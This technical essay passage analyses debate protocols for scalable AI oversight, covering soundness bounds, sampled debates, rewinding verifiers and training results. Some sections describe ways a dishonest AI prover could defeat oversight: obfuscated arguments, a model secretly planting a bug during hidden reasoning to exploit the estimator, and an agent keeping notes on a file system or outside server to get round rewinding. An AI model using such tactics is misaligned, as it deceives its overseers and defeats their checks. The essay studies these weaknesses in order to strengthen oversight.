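Some of this overhead comes from slack in the proof. The payment in round k is multiplied by r^k, so an error of δ in the unscaled test contributes only r^k × δ to the total. For d = 5, the total is then about 4.6δ instead of 12δ, and the estimator needs roughly a seventh as many corrections. But the judge's payment has no such factor, so the estimator's probabilities for the last set of subclaims must still be accurate to about η, and the growth of ρ^(2d) remains.

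A better construction would probably face the same obstacle. For the cryptographic problem of imitating ℓ secret bits, *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input* (Chen, Chung and Liao, 2018) gives a simulator about 2^ℓ/δ² times as complex as the tests it has to pass. The paper also proves that simulators which use the tests only as black boxes, and meet one further mild restriction, can improve on this by at most logarithmic factors. If the construction carried over to debate, the factor 2^(3q) would fall to about 2^q, or from 512 to 8 for three subclaims. It may not carry over, because the tests in a debate also take the estimates as input. The lower bound isn't about debate either, but it suggests that the factor 1/δ², which produces the ρ^(2d), isn't just a result of using gradient descent.

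Li and colleagues prove a lower bound for debate. If the best available decomposition has fractional block sensitivity ρ at every step, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flawed subclaim with constant probability. A method that reached this bound would need fewer queries than exhaustive search whenever ρ < q. The known proof for prover-estimator debate requires about the square of this bound, though a trained estimator may need less.

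### Reading accuracy from the payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude from their theorems that a trainer can tell whether training has succeeded by looking at the prover's average payoff. This would be very useful, since the trainer can measure the payoff without knowing any of the correct answers.

The soundness bound supports part of this claim. Let v be the average payoff over questions from μ, and suppose the estimator is within α of its best response. Then v ≤ P[correct] × R + η + α, and rearranging gives

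P[correct] ≥ (v − η − α)/R.

In the example with R = 0.0878 and η = α = 0.0018, a measured average of 0.0878 implies that at least 96 per cent of answers are correct, while an average of 0.05 implies at least 53 per cent. The inference needs neither stability nor provability, so a trainer can use it without knowing whether the prover's arguments are stable. A low average does not imply wrong answers, because a prover that is always right but supports its answers with fragile arguments may earn almost nothing.

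The weak point is the requirement that the estimator come within α of its best response. Suppose the estimator accepts whatever the prover says. The prover answers every question wrongly, and the estimator assigns each answer a probability of 1, so the prover receives the full opening reward. The estimator then accepts every subclaim, which keeps it consistent, so the intermediate rounds add nothing to the payoff. The prover steers the debate to a true leaf, so the judge's round adds nothing either. The average payoff is 0.0878, exactly what a perfect prover would get against a perfect estimator, even though every answer is wrong. The best response would have cut the payoff to 0.0018 or less, so this estimator misses its optimum by at least 0.086, about fifty times the permitted α.

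Since P[correct] cannot exceed 1, an average prover payoff above R + η + α, here 0.0913, proves that the estimator is not near its best response, however good the curve looks. But with the gullible estimator, the payoff stays below that level. To rule out such an estimator, the trainer would have to freeze the prover, keep training the estimator and see whether the payoff drops. Even then, a payoff that doesn't drop may only mean that the search was poor. The paper recommends updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against something close to a best response. This makes a small α more likely but doesn't measure it.

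Sampling error also makes the average payoff hard to measure. If the payoff of a single debate has a standard deviation of 0.5, measuring the average to within a standard error of 0.0018 takes about 81,000 debates, each with one question for the judge. With the same number of questions, the judge could check all 243 leaves of more than 330 randomly chosen answers. This would measure the share of fully supported answers at least as precisely, without any assumption about the estimator. But nobody can check every leaf of a deep tree. The payoff may also vary less once the estimator knows most answers, so fewer debates would be needed.

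The one published attempt to train both roles shows how far a training run can be from the equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) started the prover and the estimator as separate copies of a language model with one billion parameters. The two models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long, and stronger language models acted as the judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator at every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the judge's verdict. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning at every fifth iteration.

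Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The Brier score fluctuated without consistent improvement, and the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent. The prover's behaviour hardly changed from the start of training, and its average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, with prover rewards close to zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the estimator gave probabilities near one half at every level, even though it had access to the passage. The prover's subclaims also drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, so the condition on valid splits also failed.

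In theory, a badly calibrated estimator should be easy to exploit, so the prover's payoff should have been high. It was low because the prover was too weak to find the errors. A low payoff is therefore not evidence that the estimator is competent, nor is a high one evidence that the prover is honest. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives and gradient-based training, and deny that scale explains it. Their experiments can't settle this, because all the models were small, the training runs were short (the largest had 120 iterations), and the rewards were not the protocol's zero-sum payments. The estimator instead learned from the judge's verdicts on subclaims, which a trainer would not have for an obfuscated argument. The results do show that a trainer cannot just assume the seventh condition.

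### What an average leaves open

Even when every condition holds, the theorem in the example allows the prover to be wrong on almost 10 per cent of questions. These could include every change to the payment system, if such changes again make up 5 per cent of the total.

A trainer could try to protect this group by lowering ε. To guarantee at least 90 per cent correct answers among the payment changes, all the errors together must stay below 0.5 per cent of questions, which requires ε = 0.001. The estimator's permitted size must then grow 400-fold, to about 5 × 10¹² × n, and stability and provability may each fail on only one question in about 11,400. Training on payment changes alone would be less demanding, and the theorem would then hold for that narrower distribution, but someone would have to identify the group in advance.

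A bound on average error can be enough when no single mistake does much harm. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) combine debate with online training, in which the system keeps learning while in use, and expect this to give sufficient assurance in low-stakes contexts. Their argument also requires good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and guarantees that training explores enough of the possible behaviours.

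The payoff of one debate is also a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. In the earlier obfuscated argument of ten subclaims joined by AND, with d = 1 and ρ = 10, the lying prover scores 0.1 in nine debates out of ten and loses enough in the tenth to bring its average down to zero. An honest prover with a true claim scores only 1/10², or 0.01, against an honest estimator, which is a tenth of what the lying prover scores in those nine debates.

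Repeating the debate on the same question would reveal this liar, though only after thousands of rounds for an argument with ten leaves. In general, repetition gives no protection, because the estimator's errors can cancel across questions without cancelling on any single question. For example, if the estimator overrates the prover's claims about payment code and underrates those about the user interface, more debates about one payment change would only measure the overrating more precisely.

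Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the payoff as a random variable imperfectly correlated with correctness. They believe that an average-case analysis is unavoidable and leave open how to make that belief precise. They are probably right about this protocol, in which the estimator never has to find the flaw. Li and colleagues obtained a guarantee for each question, on the same class of stable problems, by making the opponent look for the flaw again.

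## Being sure of the answer to a single question

An engineer approving a single payment change needs to know whether that change is correct, not how often the prover is right on average. Li, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a protocol in October 2026 in which a challenger again picks a subclaim to dispute, but doesn't have to know which subclaim is false. It draws one at random, with probabilities set so that any lie big enough to change the result has a fair chance of being picked.

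### The protocol

The trainer fixes the combining rule M, the depth d and a limit ρ on the fractional block sensitivity of each step. The prover announces its answer, and d rounds follow, each with three steps:

1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims and says of each whether it is true or false. If M computes a different result from these answers than the prover has claimed, the prover loses.
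2. The challenger computes the fractional block sensitivity of M at the prover's stated answers. If it is above ρ, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise the challenger draws one subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that subclaim and the prover's answer to it.

After the last round, the judge answers the one claim that remains. The prover wins if its answer agrees with the judge's.

Stability in prover-estimator debate depended on the true answers, which may be unknown. The check in step 2 uses the answers the prover has just stated, so anyone can repeat it. For example, if the prover defends an AND of nine subclaims and ρ is 1.8, the challenger can point out that each of the nine is a sensitive block by itself, which already gives a total of 9.

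The probabilities in step 3 come from the companion linear program, which assigns each subclaim a weight. The weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and the sum of all the weights equals the fractional block sensitivity. The challenger draws each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by this sum.

In a vote, all the subclaims that the prover calls true have the same weight, but other rules give them unequal weights. Suppose a change is safe to deploy if the engineers can undo its database migration and at least two of three test suites pass, and the prover claims all four things. One false claim about the migration changes the result, but it takes two false claims about the suites. The best weights are 1 for the migration and 1/2 for each suite. These sum to 2.5, so the challenger picks the migration 40 per cent of the time and each suite 20 per cent of the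 time. If the migration claim is false, or if two of the suite claims are, the challenger picks a false claim 40 per cent of the time. Picking all four equally often would expose a false migration claim only 25 per cent of the time.

### Why a wrong answer loses

Suppose the prover's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let B be the set of subclaims that it also answers wrongly. M returns the wrong result on the stated answers, since otherwise the prover would have lost in step 1, but it returns the right result on the true answers. The two lists of answers differ exactly on B, so B is a sensitive block and its weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, so the challenger draws a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

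The prover's answer to that subclaim is wrong, so the same reasoning applies in the next round. After d rounds, the judge faces a wrong answer with probability at least

(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d),

and the prover loses. A prover that fails one of the checks on the way loses sooner.

This bound holds for a prover of any computing power. It also holds if the prover adapts its lies to the path so far, or changes them between debates on the same question, because the prover must always state its answers before the draw. The proof requires M to give the right result on every split it accepts. It also assumes that the judge can settle whatever claim remains after d rounds, even if a dishonest prover chose the splits, so M must reject splits that leave the subclaims as hard as the claim being split.

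An honest prover never loses if it has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, whatever the challenger does, so honesty is a dominant strategy for the prover. For the challenger, honesty is dominant only when the debate is repeated many times. In a single run, a challenger that happens to know which subclaim is false would do better to pick it than to draw one at random. Li and colleagues therefore repeat the debate on the order of ρ^d × log n times, where n is the length of the question, and require the prover to win every run. An honest challenger then almost always defeats a wrong answer, so it has almost nothing to gain from another strategy.

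Outside the class of stable arguments, the protocol can reward exaggeration. Suppose 50 of 99 papers support a statement, a majority is enough, and the limit on sensitivity is ρ = 4. A prover that reports this honestly has a sensitivity of 50 and loses immediately. If it claims that 70 papers support the statement, its sensitivity is 70/21, or about 3.3, and it passes the check. With d = 1, a single run exposes one of the 20 false subclaims only 29 per cent of the time. Repeated runs would eventually expose the exaggeration, but a trainer who rewarded single runs would teach the prover to overstate its evidence for a correct answer.

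### Eighty-five debates instead of 59,049 leaves

In a tree of depth 5 where every claim rests on a majority of nine subclaims, and the prover says that all nine are true, ρ = 1.8. One run then catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/1.8⁵, or 5.3 per cent. Each false claim must have at least five false subclaims, so a prover that lies as little as possible has 5⁵ = 3,125 false leaves out of 59,049. This is also 5.3 per cent, so the bound is exact for that prover.

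The chance that a wrong answer survives N runs is at most (1 − 0.0529)^N. This falls below 1 per cent at N = 85, so after 85 judgments the judge has at least a 99 per cent chance of having exposed a wrong answer. The prover must answer 45 subclaims in each run, or 3,825 in all, and it never writes out the rest of the tree.

| Rule and stated answers, d = 5 | ρ | Chance of catching a wrong answer in one run, at least | Runs for 99 per cent | Leaves |
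|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 9, all true | 1.8 | 5.3% | 85 | 59,049 |
| Majority of 9, 6 true | 3 | 0.41% | 1,117 | 59,049 |
| Large vote of 99, two thirds true | 4 | 0.10% | 4,714 | 9.5 billion |
| AND of 9, all true | 9 | 0.0017% | about 272,000 | 59,049 |

For the AND, the debates take the judge more than four times as much work as checking every leaf, because independent runs often return to leaves the judge has already seen. For the large vote, they take only a tiny fraction of the work of checking every leaf. The vote also shows an advantage over prover-estimator debate, because the challenger needs only 99 weights, whereas the estimator would need a joint distribution over 2⁹⁹ combinations. The weights for a vote follow from symmetry, but finding them for an irregular rule may require solving a linear program with up to 2^q constraints.

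### When the judge sometimes slips

Li and colleagues model a judge who never errs, so the error calculation here extends their results. Suppose the judge gives a wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, independently on each question. An honest prover then loses at least one of its 85 runs with probability 1 − 0.99⁸⁵, or 57 per cent, so a rule that rejects the prover after one loss would reject most correct answers.

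The rule must instead reject the prover only after a set number of losses. An honest prover now loses 1 per cent of its runs, and a prover with a wrong answer loses at least 0.0529 × 0.99 + 0.9471 × 0.01, or 6.2 per cent. With 232 runs and a threshold of seven losses, the chance of a wrong verdict is below 1 per cent whether the prover is honest or has a wrong answer.

The judge's errors increase the number of runs needed much more in deeper trees. At d = 10, a run catches a wrong answer with a probability of only about 0.28 per cent, so the trainer has to distinguish a loss rate of 1 per cent from one of 1.27 per cent. That takes roughly 32,000 runs, compared with about 1,640 if the judge never erred.

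Checking only the losses takes fewer judgments. Whenever the judge rules against the prover, two more people can answer the same question, and the majority decides. At d = 5, this exposes a wrong answer in 86 runs with more than 99 per cent probability, and an honest prover loses only 1.7 per cent of the time. The procedure takes about 88 judgments on average for an honest prover. But it only works if people make mistakes independently, because asking more people doesn't correct a misconception that most of them share.

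### Two judges that no checker can tell apart

Eighty-five judgments is a lot for one code change, but the lower bound of Li and colleagues means no protocol with a black-box judge can use many fewer.

Suppose the whole tree is on the table. The judge and an honest challenger work together as a single checker, who may read the tree, talk to the prover and ask up to m questions, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers. Every leaf asks a different question. Call the actual judge Y, and suppose that under Y's answers every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. Then another judge, N, is possible under whom the main claim has the opposite truth value, although

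| P[the checker accepts under Y] − P[the checker accepts under N] | ≤ m × ρ^(−d).

The prover follows the same script in both cases. If the main claim is true under Y, the script is an honest argument under Y and an argument with a hidden flaw under N.

Constructing N means finding leaves that can together change the result but that the checker rarely asks about. Let a(s) be the probability that the checker asks about leaf s when the judge is Y. These probabilities add up to at most m. Dividing a(s) by their sum gives how likely the checker is to ask about s relative to all the leaves.

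In any single step, some sensitive block has a share of at most 1/ρ. The best block weights total at least ρ, and the weights of the blocks containing any given subclaim add up to at most 1. So if we draw a block with probability proportional to its weight, it contains any given subclaim with probability at most 1/ρ. The average share of a block drawn this way is therefore at most 1/ρ, so at least one block has a share no larger than that.

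For a tree, we repeat this step at every level. At the top, a subclaim's share is the sum of the shares of all the leaves below it. Some sensitive block of subclaims has a share of at most 1/ρ. Below each subclaim in this block, we choose another such block, and so on down to the leaves. The chosen leaves form a set H with a share of at most ρ^(−d). Changing the answers on H changes every chosen claim above them, including the main claim.

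Let N give the opposite of Y's answer on H and the same answer everywhere else. If the checker makes the same random choices under both judges, its two runs are identical until it queries a leaf in H. The probability that it ever does is at most m × ρ^(−d), which proves the bound.

A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε under both judges must accept under one of them far more often than under the other. The difference has to be at least 1 − 2ε, so

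m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d.

Being 99 per cent certain of the answer for the majority of nine takes at least 19 questions. The protocol uses 85, and at this level of certainty the ratio between the two numbers stays about the same at every depth. For the AND of nine, a checker must ask about at least 57,869 of the 59,049 leaves.

In prover-estimator debate, indistinguishability protects the judge, because a prover that can't tell the estimator's answers from the true ones can't exploit their errors. Here it keeps the judge from being sure of the answer, because a correct but fragile argument under Y looks the same as a flawed one under N to anybody who hasn't asked nearly every question, regardless of their intelligence or computing power.

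The bound counts the challenger's questions as well as the judge's. That explains how doubly-efficient debate can settle even an AND with one human answer, because the challenger consults its own model of the judge at every step, and those consultations count towards m. A challenger that predicts the judge well could do the same in sampled debates. It could follow 85 random paths, compare the prover's answer at each leaf with its own prediction, and show the judge only a leaf where they differ, so the human would answer one question.

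The theorem also needs N to be a possible judge. If all nine leaves of an AND are the same question, one answer settles them all, so Li and colleagues require the questions to be different. For the false claim that 10,117 is prime, a judge who said that 67 doesn't divide the number would be wrong about the arithmetic, and Fermat's test shows that the claim is false without looking at any leaf. So a protocol can get below the bound if something known about the judge rules N out.

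### Robust judgments inside a fragile calculation

The challenger in this protocol only solves a linear program and draws a random number. When M is an explicit rule, a short program could do both, so a second AI system would be unnecessary. This matters because, as Chen and colleagues object, debate relies on two equally capable systems with the right incentives, one of which has to be truthful.

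Their own single-prover protocols, published in July 2026, cover ε-robust computations, which tolerate changes to a fraction ε of the judge's answers. The computation is a circuit, a network of simple logical operations in which some gates send a question to the judge. The robustness requirement applies only to the judge's answers. The circuit can also include a million bookkeeping steps that must all be right, because these are ordinary mathematics and a conventional proof system can verify them.

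Robustness roughly limits ρ. Li and colleagues note that an ε-robust computation has a fractional block sensitivity of at most the order of 1/ε, since equal weights for all the answers satisfy the companion program. Unequal weights can give a smaller value. In the deployment example, one wrong answer out of four can change the result, so equal weights give 4, while the best weights give 2.5.

In the simpler case, no question depends on an earlier answer. The prover has a list of all the questions and answers in the computation, and the verifier, a program that can consult the judge, checks the claimed output by reading a few entries. It uses an interactive proof of proximity, which rejects any list that differs in more than a fraction ε of its entries from every list that would give the claimed output. If the claimed output is wrong, robustness guarantees that the true list differs this much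 from every such list, so the method would reject the true list.

But the verifier doesn't have the true list and must ask the prover for entries. It checks each answer with the judge, and a second proof confirms that each question is the one the computation would have asked. If the questions and answers are correct, the entries come from the true list, and the verifier rejects with high probability. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover could still adapt its list to the entries the verifier requests, so it must start by sending checksums that allow only one list close to the correct one. For an error probability of 2^(−σ), the judge answers on the order of σ/ε questions when none depends on an earlier answer. With several levels of dependent questions, this number grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels.

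Another protocol, by Chen and colleagues, doesn't need robustness and asks the judge only one question. It assumes instead that the judge's answers follow a low-degree polynomial over a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which arithmetic wraps around. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes the questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point u and asks the judge whether F(u) is the right answer to the question G(u). Two different one-variable polynomials of degree 1,000 agree on at most 1,000 points, so in a field of a billion numbers, this check would miss a single false answer for at most one in a million choices of u.

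This assumption rules out the second judge in the lower bound, because N differs from Y on only a few leaves, which is impossible for two different low-degree polynomials. But nobody has shown that human judgement has this form, and G(u) is usually not a question a person could understand. Chen and colleagues point out that any database can be extended to such a polynomial. However, the value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts has to process the whole database to answer one question. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a first step towards judges that a simple machine-learning model could imitate. This protocol's security also depends on cryptography.

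### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) made the single-prover approach for robust computations considerably more efficient. It uses the verifier's ability to save the state of an AI model and return to it later. The model then has no memory of what happened in between. Barnes and colleagues used saved copies in a similar way to stop debaters from changing their meaning.

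The prover first computes a long proof, which contains the judge's answers and the value of every gate, but doesn't send it. Each time the verifier reads an entry, it resets the prover to its state just after finishing the proof and asks for that entry alone. The prover can't adjust its answer to the verifier's other questions because it has no access to them. This has the same effect as fixing the proof in advance and needs no cryptography.

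The proof is written in an error-correcting code, so the encodings of two different messages differ in a constant fraction of positions. One false bookkeeping step therefore affects so many entries that a few random reads are enough to find a problem. The judge's answers must be checked separately, because a prover can write a false answer into a consistent proof. The verifier picks (ln 6)/ε of these answers at random, rounded up, and checks each with the judge. If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be false, and the sample misses all the false ones with probability at most 1/6. Failures in checking the code and in reading entries from it add at most 1/12 each, so the verifier accepts a wrong output with probability at most 1/3.

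For the tree of majorities of nine, ε is about 0.053, so one execution takes 34 judgments. Five executions take 170 judgments and reduce the error to below half a per cent. The judge therefore does about as much work as in the sampled debates, but the prover does more, because it has to carry out the entire computation, including all 59,049 leaves. Someone must also have written the computation down as a circuit beforehand, whereas in the protocol of Li and colleagues the splits can emerge during the debate.

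Guan and colleagues also implemented the protocol and tested it on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that guesses a digit from six visible pixels. Each circuit showed it many random selections of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image was, say, a 7. The largest circuits contained 67 million questions. At an error bound of 2^(−40), the verifier asked the classifier a median of about 76 questions, a number that hardly changed with circuit size. For the largest circuits, the verifier took an eighth of the time needed to run the circuit, not counting the one-time work of reading it, while the prover took about 60 times as long. The experiment shows that the protocol can run at this size, but it is not evidence that the questions people care about are robust, since a vote over many random views of one picture is robust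 by design.

The guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes that the verifier doesn't erase. An AI agent with access to a file system or an outside server could record which entries the verifier had already requested and adapt its later answers. Rewinding therefore has to cover everything the agent can write to, not only the model.

### Whether a proof may look inside the judge

The remaining way past the bound is to use knowledge of how the judge arrives at answers. The proof of IP = PSPACE does this for precisely defined computations. It translates logic into arithmetic by replacing "x and y" with x × y, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the right results when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. The verifier checks the prover's claims about the formulas at random points of a large finite field, which almost always exposes a false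 claim.

If the formula contains an answer from the judge, the verifier needs the judge's value at such a point too. A computer stores a question like "is this clause of the contract clear?" as a string of zeros and ones, and no person can say what the answer would be if the third bit were 5. In complexity theory, a theorem relativises if it remains true when every party can consult the same black box, whatever the box contains. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, but the debate theorem of 2018 does.

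In *The need to relativise in debate* (June 2025), Irving argued that a theorem about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because we can ask people questions but can't write a person out as a circuit. Irving offered this as a heuristic, and only for cases where something like a human does the checking. An exception would be welcome, since methods that don't relativise are often stronger.

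Li and colleagues agree that the classical methods probably can't be adapted to human judgement, because that would require something like reading the code that implements that judgement. Their lower bound shows that no black-box protocol can do much better than theirs on fragile arguments. But they take this to mean that progress on those arguments requires some weaker assumption about the judge, even if nobody yet knows which one.

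The classical methods would apply to a trained model of the judge, because anyone with the model's weights can write it out as a circuit. But they would prove only that an answer agrees with the model. On a fragile argument, a single leaf where the model and the person disagree can reverse the result, so the black-box problem would remain: we would need to know whether the model is right on every leaf.

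UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a related open problem, which is whether techniques from proofs with several provers could restore counterarguments and cross-examination to prover-estimator debate without bringing back obfuscated arguments. The best-known theorem about such proofs, MIP = NEXP, doesn't relativise either, as Guan and colleagues note. Their rewinding method is closely related to these proofs and does work with any black-box judge, but only for computations that can tolerate some wrong answers.

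## Checking whether trained debaters meet the conditions

Prover-estimator debate and the sampled debates of Li and colleagues reward an honest prover properly only if its argument is stable. How useful they are therefore depends on how many true answers have stable arguments, which no theorem establishes. When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced prover-estimator debate in June 2025, Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods.

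### The dispute over stable arguments

Pfau, who worked on the 2025 safety case sketch, asked Barnes why not, since an estimator can defeat a wrong answer even if the argument for it is unstable. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem for completeness. In their 2020 post, she and Christiano had asked how to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones with the same structure. She thinks the new protocol does not solve the examples in that post.

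The corrected payments support her claim about the primality example. An honest prover says that RSA-2048 is composite and supports this with a long proof that the primality test works. Every lemma in the proof has to hold, so an estimator can spread its error in small amounts across them, as with the AND of nine subclaims. The honest prover then earns almost nothing, as does a dishonest one who lists intervals without factors.

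Brown-Cohen and Irving hold that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety, and they say they have not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving also agreed with Barnes's comment. So there is little dispute about the theorem, and the open question is how often a true answer has only fragile support.

Barnes sees hope that the problem rarely comes up. It may be hard to build an obfuscated argument for an arbitrary claim, and she finds it plausible that her own recipe for doing so fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. Or debaters may usually be able to find a compact and stable argument for whatever they know. The honest debaters in the 2020 experiments may have used poor tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

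But she thinks counterexamples are easy to find, and cites Christiano's example of unsupervised translation. A model can learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, without any translated sentences. It may then choose one reading of a phrase because that reading fits an enormous number of passages slightly better than the alternative.

A simplified calculation shows why this is hard to defend in a debate. Suppose 510,000 out of a million clues favour the right reading. If each clue were an independent coin flip, that count would be 20 standard deviations above an even split, so the evidence is overwhelming. But the majority disappears if an opponent gets 10,000 of those 510,000 clues wrong, so ρ = 51. Even with d = 1, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/51², or about 0.0004. The argument also isn't compact, since nobody could write out a million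 clues.

Barnes's other hope is a protocol that can detect whether an argument follows the structure of the debaters' understanding. A mathematician who reads the proof of a primality test can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, and would know which branch to follow if the proof contained a flaw. But nobody has a similar sense of which interval contains a factor. If a protocol could detect this difference, the judge could trust some long and fragile proofs. It would still miss anything a model has learned but cannot support with an argument a person could understand. Barnes does not propose a method, so for now experiments can test only the first hope.

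Pfau suggested a dataset for this purpose, in which debaters argue about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters see the textbook's proof, but the judge doesn't. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the judge can't settle the question by checking the mathematics. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or standard, and Pfau finds it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like. If models that know the answer still cannot find a stable argument for it, they fail the condition.

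A trainer could also measure ρ directly on questions where the true answer to every subclaim is known. For the earlier example with q = 3 and d = 5, the theorem allows an unstable argument on at most one question in about 570. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is this low, the trainer would need about 1,700 questions with no unstable arguments. Each question's tree contains 121 splits, so the trainer would have to calculate ρ for more than 200,000 splits. The trainer must also check that the prover can answer all the subclaims.

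### Votes over independent evidence

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered a general way to make fragile arguments stable. For every question the judge would have to answer, the prover finds s other questions that bear on it. Each answer must point to the truth with high probability, whatever the other answers are. A majority vote over these s answers then replaces the original answer. Von Neumann used the same idea in 1956 to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The 2025 theorem required s to grow exponentially with the debate's depth d, on the order of cᵈ for an argument of nᶜ steps. With c = 2 and d = 5, and ignoring constants, this is about 32 independent pieces of evidence for every question.

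The July 2026 revision by Brown-Cohen and colleagues omits this theorem without explanation, but the corrected definition of stability supplies a reason. Suppose a code change is correct only if three modules are, and a majority vote of nine independent tests decides whether each module is correct. All 27 tests give the right result. Under the 2025 definition, with a 10 per cent limit on the conditional error for each test, the conclusion would be wrong less than 0.3 per cent of the time, so the majority votes would have made the argument very stable.

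Under the corrected definition, the estimator can choose one module at random and call five of its nine tests misleading. The conclusion is then always wrong, although each test has only a 5/27 (18.5 per cent) chance of being called misleading, so ρ = 27/5 = 5.4. Without the votes, the AND of three modules has ρ = 3, so the extra evidence makes the argument less stable. With d = 1, the honest prover's guaranteed reward falls from 0.11 to 0.034.

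Other ways of combining the tests can't solve this either. If each module has its own evidence, its rule adds at least 1 to the total ρ, so the total for three modules is at least 3. Making the evidence independent doesn't restrict how an estimator can misrepresent it. Independent tests may still help against an estimator that makes ordinary, scattered mistakes.

The revision still supports arguments whose conclusion depends on a vote, such as the review in which two-thirds of the studies find a drug effective, but it no longer supports the claim that enough independent evidence makes any argument stable.

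The 2025 construction also reduced safety, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out. Once a vote replaces the original question, soundness covers only the result of the vote. If all nine tests rest on the same misreading of the refund policy, the debate can correctly establish that most of them pass while the code is wrong. The protocol does not check whether the tests are independent, so somebody has to establish that by other means.

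### Flaws that only the prover knows about

Soundness requires an estimator with access to the prover's abilities, but it doesn't require stable arguments. Irving explained this in the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen. Gurkenglas, who had asked about hidden flaws, replied that there were probably good reasons to assume that the prover can't hide a flaw, but that the paper didn't seem to mention the assumption. Irving conceded that the paper never stated it explicitly because its authors had worked with it for so long. He wrote that any such result needs some guarantee that the estimator knows what the prover knows.

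The mathematical model guarantees this by defining a strategy so that the prover's moves are a fixed function of the question and the messages so far, with no private notes or coin flips. The estimator can call that function to get the subclaim the prover would pick, as it did when it corrected for the prover's hunches.

A language model can break this assumption. Suppose it writes ten functions, decides at random during its hidden reasoning to put a bug in the seventh, and claims that the code is correct. The estimator, a second copy of the model, has the same abilities but no record of that decision. It may suspect a bug and give each function a 10 per cent chance of containing it. The prover then picks the seventh function and bets that the estimator's 90 per cent chance of it being correct is too high, and the judge finds the bug. With d = 1, the prover earns 0.9 for a wrong answer, whereas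 an honest prover with ten correct functions is guaranteed only 0.01.

So the prover gets its highest payoff by exposing its own bug. If training rewards this, the failure is easy to see because the prover's average payoff rises far above what any honest prover could get against a competent estimator. A prover that keeps the bug secret is harder to notice. If the estimator believes all ten functions are correct, the prover can steer the debate to one of the nine good ones and get the same 0.01 as an honest prover. This gives up a much larger reward, so the debaters are not at the theorem's equilibrium. It could still happen because training may not have found the better strategy yet, or the model may be pursuing something other than the reward.

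Irving's remedy is to let the estimator read the prover's thoughts. A trainer could test it by having the prover plant flaws in recorded places and comparing the prover's reward with and without that access. If the reward stays high with access, the prover still knows something that the estimator can't find out. The test covers only flaws planted on request, though, and a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what it knows.

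*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this condition seriously. It argues that AI systems will surpass people mostly through facts learned about the world, and much less through raw computation. Two systems with equal computing power but different training data could then know very different things, so equal computation would be a poor substitute for shared knowledge.

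### Training an estimator that keeps up

The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, so training still has to find it, even if the estimator has access to everything it needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise updating the estimator more often than the prover, which follows from the order of moves in the theorem. The guarantee compares prover strategies by what each earns after the estimator has adapted to it. If the estimator lags, the prover learns from a different comparison. For example, if the estimator accepts everything, right and wrong answers earn the same, so an update doesn't push the prover toward the right ones. If the estimator improves but the prover changes just as quickly, the prover can switch to a new hunch each time the estimator has corrected for the last one.

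The theory does not determine how many updates are enough. In the example with q = 3 and d = 5, the squared-distance bound is about 330 million corrections per round for one frozen prover. This is a worst case, and a slowly changing prover leaves most of the earlier corrections useful, so a real estimator may need far fewer. But the five-to-one ratio that Guan and Hou used has no special justification. The frozen-prover test is a better guide. If the prover's payoff drops a lot, the estimator has been getting too few updates.

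Lechner and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether debaters can learn the right answers from verdicts alone. In each round of their model, the debaters face a new question, the prover proposes an answer, and both sides argue. The debaters then see the verdict but never the true answer. They know that the judge comes from a given set, but not which one it is. A round counts as a mistake if the prover's answer is wrong, whoever wins the debate.

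The worst-case number of losses is a poor objective for choosing a challenger, because a prover who is always right and always has an irrefutable argument beats every challenger in every round. By that measure, all challengers are equally good, including one that never objects. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that a challenger could have avoided, which they call its regret. The number of mistakes is then at most the prover's regret plus the challenger's, because the prover makes no mistake when its argument is irrefutable, and in every other round one side suffers a loss that counts towards its regret.

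The example has a single yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. One argument always leads the judge to the truth, whatever the challenger says. With the other, weaker argument, the judge adopts the challenger's reply. The prover starts with a random combination of answer and argument and changes it only after a loss. With probability 1/4, it starts with the wrong answer and the weaker argument. In that case, if the challenger always agrees, the prover never loses and keeps repeating the wrong answer. With such a challenger, on average, at least a quarter of all rounds are mistakes, even though the prover loses at most 1.5 times. If the challenger always disagrees, the expected total number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however long training lasts.

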